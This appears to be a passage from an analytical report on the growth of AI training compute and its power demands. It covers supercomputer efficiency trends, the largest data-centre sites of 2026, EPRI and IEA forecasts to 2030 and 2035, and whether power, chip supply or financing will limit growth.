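Longer training runs help only for a while. Many of the largest now last about 100 days, and if their length grew 26 percent a year, they would reach 400 days in six years. Runs longer than 14 or 15 months make little sense, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and algorithms would finish at the same time with a better model. Extending a run from 100 to 400 days allows four times the computation on the same cluster, less than one year of growth at the fivefold rate.

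### Power and performance of AI supercomputers

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled Epoch AI's supercomputer dataset and fitted trends to the 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest when they started operating between 2019 and 2025.

| Quantity | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, 16-bit | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7× |
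| Power | 2.0× | 1.6–2.2× |
| Performance per watt, fitted separately | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.5–1.8× |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7× |

Dividing performance growth by power growth gives an efficiency gain of 1.25 times a year, less than the 1.34 from the separate fit. The difference is within the uncertainty, since the two figures would be equal if power had grown 1.87 times a year. Power use per chip, including each chip's share of cooling and other equipment, rose about 25 percent a year.

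The fitted efficiency trend partly reflects chip datasheets, because Pilz and colleagues estimated a system's power from the number and type of its chips when the owner did not report it. Their dataset also covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

The record holders at either end of the period show a smaller gain. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, performed 3.46 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2019 using 13 megawatts. Colossus, which the AI company xAI built in Memphis, performed 1.98 × 10²⁰ in March 2025 using about 300 megawatts. Colossus had 57 times the performance and needed 23 times the power, so overall efficiency rose 2.5-fold in about six years, or 16 percent a year. Chip efficiency improved 3.4-fold, but the power needed rose from 1.6 times the accelerators' rated power at Summit to 2.1 times at Colossus. A chip forecast can therefore overstate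 the gain at the site if the equipment around the chips uses a growing share of the power.

In the supercomputer data, the performance of the largest company-owned systems, measured in each system's fastest number format, grew 3.0-fold a year. The largest training runs also became 1.4 times longer each year. Together, these imply that training computation grew 4.2-fold a year, the same rate that Epoch researchers measured between 2018 and 2024.

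### The largest sites of 2026

Colossus is no longer the largest site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts three sites above 800 megawatts, about the average electricity demand of the city of San Diego, in November 2026. The next table shows those estimates alongside the computing power that Epoch AI projected for the sites earlier in the year. Computing power is in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 accelerators that would have the same speed.

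| Site | Operator and main user | Power of computing equipment (MW) | H100 equivalents | Watts per H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 820,000 | 1,260 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 946 | 1,100,000 | 860 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,000,000 | 820 |

The New Carlisle, Indiana, site has the most power of the three but the least computing power. EPRI lists Amazon's Trainium 2 chips for New Carlisle and 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for Abilene. If New Carlisle were as efficient as Abilene, it would have about 1.26 million H100 equivalents, or 50% more than with Trainium 2.

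Epoch AI estimates these power figures from satellite images, permits and knowledge of how companies build data centres, not from meter readings. The Abilene figure agrees with Nvidia's specifications, however. A 1,200-watt Blackwell needs about 2,090 watts when its servers and networks are included. It is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so it needs about 835 watts per H100 equivalent.

The figures also leave out cooling and losses in the power supply, which add 10 to 30 percent at large AI sites, according to EPRI. With these included, New Carlisle would need between 1,140 and 1,350 megawatts. Pilz and colleagues measured a trend of power doubling every year, which would take Colossus's 300 megawatts in March 2025 to 950 by November 2026. The largest site is 20 to 40 percent above that. When they wrote, they knew of no operating campus above one gigawatt.

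Records for power and computing power at a single site give another estimate of the efficiency gain. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, growing 2.3-fold a year. The computing power record has doubled every seven months, growing 3.3-fold a year. Dividing the two gives an efficiency gain of 43 percent a year, but the doubling times are rounded. If each is off by up to half a month, the gain could be anywhere from 26 to 63 percent. Both records also rely on estimates for the same sites, so they do not independently confirm the trend from datasheets.

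### Efficiency assumptions in forecasts of training runs

Epoch AI's 2024 study asked whether training computation could keep growing fourfold each year until 2030. On that trend, the largest run in 2030 would take 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 5,000 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers expected its power to grow much less, for three reasons:

- Chips would become 4 times as efficient, because accelerators for machine learning had improved 1.28 times a year between 2010 and 2024.
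- Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training, for another factor of 2.
- Runs would last 3 times as long.

Together these give a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's 27 megawatts, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

EPRI and Epoch AI updated the calculation in 2025. They expected training computation to keep growing 4.2-fold a year and run lengths to grow more slowly than before, by 10 to 20 percent a year. They assumed that chip efficiency would improve by either 33 or 52 percent a year. The lower rate is the average of 26 percent for a broad set of accelerators and 40 percent for the leading ones. The higher rate adds the gain from switching to 8-bit training, spread over five years. According to Epoch AI's summary, power for the largest training run will grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year and reach 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

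The white paper also projects the power demand of all AI data centres. The computing capacity of installed Nvidia chips was growing by a factor of 2.3 a year, and dividing this by an annual efficiency gain of 1.4 gives a growth factor of 1.64 for power demand. At that rate, demand would rise from 10 gigawatts worldwide in 2025 to 120 gigawatts by 2030.

The next table shows how these results change if chip efficiency improves by half or twice the assumed yearly percentage while computation grows as planned. The EPRI row for the largest run uses the midpoints of the efficiency and run-length ranges and starts from 100 megawatts in 2025.

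| Forecast for 2030 | Assumed efficiency gain per year | Result | Rate halved | Rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2024), largest run | 28%, plus 8-bit training | 5.6 GW | 11 GW | 1.9 GW |
| EPRI (2025), largest run | 42% | 11 GW | 25 GW | 3 GW |
| EPRI (2025), all AI data centres | 40% | 120 GW | 260 GW | 34 GW |

The power forecasts therefore depend heavily on the efficiency rate, but the date at which a training run of a given size becomes possible depends on it much less. If the power supply is fixed and the 2024 study's rate is halved, the largest feasible run in 2030 is about half as big. If training runs grow fourfold a year, that is a delay of less than six months.

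The starting point can matter as much as the growth rate. Epoch AI later estimated that AI data centres had reached about 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025, three times the white paper's baseline. If that grew at the same rate of 1.64 times a year, it would reach about 360 gigawatts by the end of 2030, more than a quarter of the 1,300 gigawatts that all US power plants can generate.

EPRI warns that the factors in its formula also affect one another. If developers already use all the power they can get, a more efficient chip lets them train larger models but does not reduce their electricity use. If training runs were shorter, developers might accept slower growth in computation instead of building larger clusters. The "rate doubled" column is less certain than it looks, because developers might use part of the saving for more computation.

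Pilz and colleagues extend the power trend directly, so they don't need to assume how chip efficiency will change. They project that the leading system in June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts of power, two million chips and 200 billion dollars' worth of hardware. A change in chip efficiency would alter this forecast only after it affected the power use of new systems.

### The GPU performance limit and the IEA scenarios

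*Predicting GPU Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, Epoch, 2022) projected that GPUs of the existing kind would stop getting faster between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second. It assumed that transistors would keep shrinking on trend until they were about the size of a silicon atom. The H100 does 6.7 × 10¹³, so the limit is 1.5 to 15 times its speed.

The timing of the plateau in this forecast depends mostly on how fast transistors shrink. At half the forecast pace, the plateau would come between about 2032 and 2048, and at twice the pace between about 2025 and 2029. Its height would change little, because it depends mainly on the size of the final transistor. The projection does not include the power a chip at the plateau would draw, so it cannot by itself forecast electricity use.

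The International Energy Agency started from the chips that manufacturers ship and estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. It projected about 945 for 2030 and gave four scenarios for 2035.

| IEA scenario for 2035 | Electricity use (TWh) | Growth per year from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off (faster AI adoption) | 1,700 | 14% |
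| Base | 1,200 | 10% |
| High Efficiency | 970 | 8% |
| Headwinds (slower AI adoption) | 700 | 5% |

The IEA does not give a single rate of chip improvement, so readers cannot test how a faster or slower rate would change its projections. Its High Efficiency scenario uses 19 percent less electricity than its base scenario, an extra saving of only 2 percent a year. Published estimates of the rate of chip improvement differ by far more, ranging from 26 to 40 percent a year.

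EPRI reports that AI servers account for about 15 percent of data-centre electricity use and that the IEA expects demand from AI data centres to quadruple by 2030, which would raise AI's use from about 62 to 250 terawatt-hours. Suppose this projection assumes that AI servers become 40 percent more efficient each year. By a rough calculation, if they improved by only 20 percent a year and did the same amount of computation, AI would need about 630 terawatt-hours in 2030, and all data centres would need 1,320 instead of 945. If they improved by 80 percent a year, AI's use would fall slightly, from 62 to 55, and the total would be 750.

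A forecast that counts chip shipments would miss most of the difference that efficiency makes to computing growth. The same number of 1,200-watt chips uses the same electricity whether the chips are fast or slow, but faster chips do more computation.

### What the roadmaps' record suggests

Buyers of AI accelerators got past the ITRS's limit of about 120 watts per chip by paying for better cooling. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's plateau also applies per chip, so a developer whose chips stop getting faster can still put more dies into each package, switch to shorter number formats or buy more chips. Developers often buy more chips. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the number of chips in the leading systems grows by a factor of 1.6 each year.

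Adding chips does not get around a limit on energy per operation, because every additional operation uses more electricity. A data centre of Blackwell accelerators does about 0.85 trillion 16-bit operations per joule at its peak, and about 0.34 trillion at 40 percent utilisation. At the lower rate, training the 2 × 10²⁹-operation model would take 163 terawatt-hours, almost as much as the 176 that all US data centres used in 2023. Over 300 days, that is an average of 23 gigawatts. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could halve both the energy and the average power. Splitting the run between regions would spread the load over more power plants but would not reduce the total.

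Ho and colleagues estimated that the efficiency of conventional chips could rise to a ceiling of about 200 times that of the H100. Counting from 2022, reaching it would take 16 years if efficiency improves by 40 percent a year and 23 years at 26 percent. The low end of their range, 40 times the H100, would take 11 years at 40 percent. Once chips reach the ceiling, each doubling of computation would double electricity use, unless developers switch to a different kind of chip or use numbers with fewer bits.

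The AI forecasts also resemble the early ITRS clock projections, which extended a trend without accounting for power. They extend the fourfold growth in training computation, and the identity only converts that growth into the gigawatts needed to sustain it. The 9 gigawatts for 2030 are therefore a requirement in the roadmaps' sense. EPRI makes this fairly clear by saying that its forecast leaves out limits on the power supply and that fourfold growth must almost certainly slow by the 2030s. If the power of the largest run started at one gigawatt and doubled every year for a decade, it would grow a thousandfold and come close to the capacity of all US power plants.

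### Whether power or chip supply binds first

Epoch AI's 2024 study concluded that power would probably limit training runs first and chip production second, but its estimates for the two overlapped widely. By 2030, power would allow a run spread over several US sites to use 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ operations, and chip production would allow 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. Pilz and colleagues also expected power to be the main constraint. Their projected 2030 system would need two million chips, only 1 to 27 percent of that year's production, but it would also need 9 gigawatts, more than any industrial site had ever used.

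The argument that power will limit the growth of AI computing rests mostly on how long it takes to expand the grid. In the United States, a new transmission line typically takes about ten years, connecting a new power plant to the grid takes about five, and a large transformer can take two to arrive. Some developers now plan to operate without the grid. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that the largest projects proposed in the first half of 2026 still rely entirely on their own generation. This could mean that the grid is an obstacle, or that developers have found a way around it.

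Power may not limit growth much, because it costs less than the chips. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that building and running gas power plants for an H100 would add about 20 percent to the chip's price of 30,000 dollars, or about 40 percent for the chips of 2030. A developer willing to pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too. In December 2025 Epoch AI's researchers argued that power is less of a bottleneck in the United States than most people think. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. OpenAI's Abilene site had 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026 and about 0.8 in November.

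Demand for computing seems to be growing faster than the chip industry can meet it. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Supply can still jump, as it did when Google's chip partner Broadcom doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026.

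In China, chips are the more obvious limit. Chinese manufacturers cannot buy the most advanced equipment for making AI chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has an estimated 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power.

The main limit on the growth of AI computing may be power for a single site and chip supply for the whole industry. By late 2025 manufacturers had delivered chips equivalent to roughly 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The largest site then had the equivalent of about 470,000, or 3 percent. A single developer can get enough chips for a record site by outbidding others, but finding enough power in one place is harder. The industry's growth depends on how many chips factories can make. If chips become 40 percent more efficient each year and the computing capacity sold grows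 2.5 times a year, each year's new chips need 1.8 times as much power as the previous year's. If utilities and developers cannot connect power that quickly, power will limit the industry as well.

Financing is another possible limit. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. In August its researchers judged from Anthropic's construction plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment, along with shortages of chips or energy, among the most credible reasons for a slowdown before 2030.

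Site power will be a harder constraint if the record for a single site keeps rising at its recent pace. Doubling every ten months from New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts would bring the largest site to 9 gigawatts by mid-2029. OpenAI expects its Stargate programme, one of the largest in the industry, to reach just over 9 gigawatts in 2029, across seven sites.
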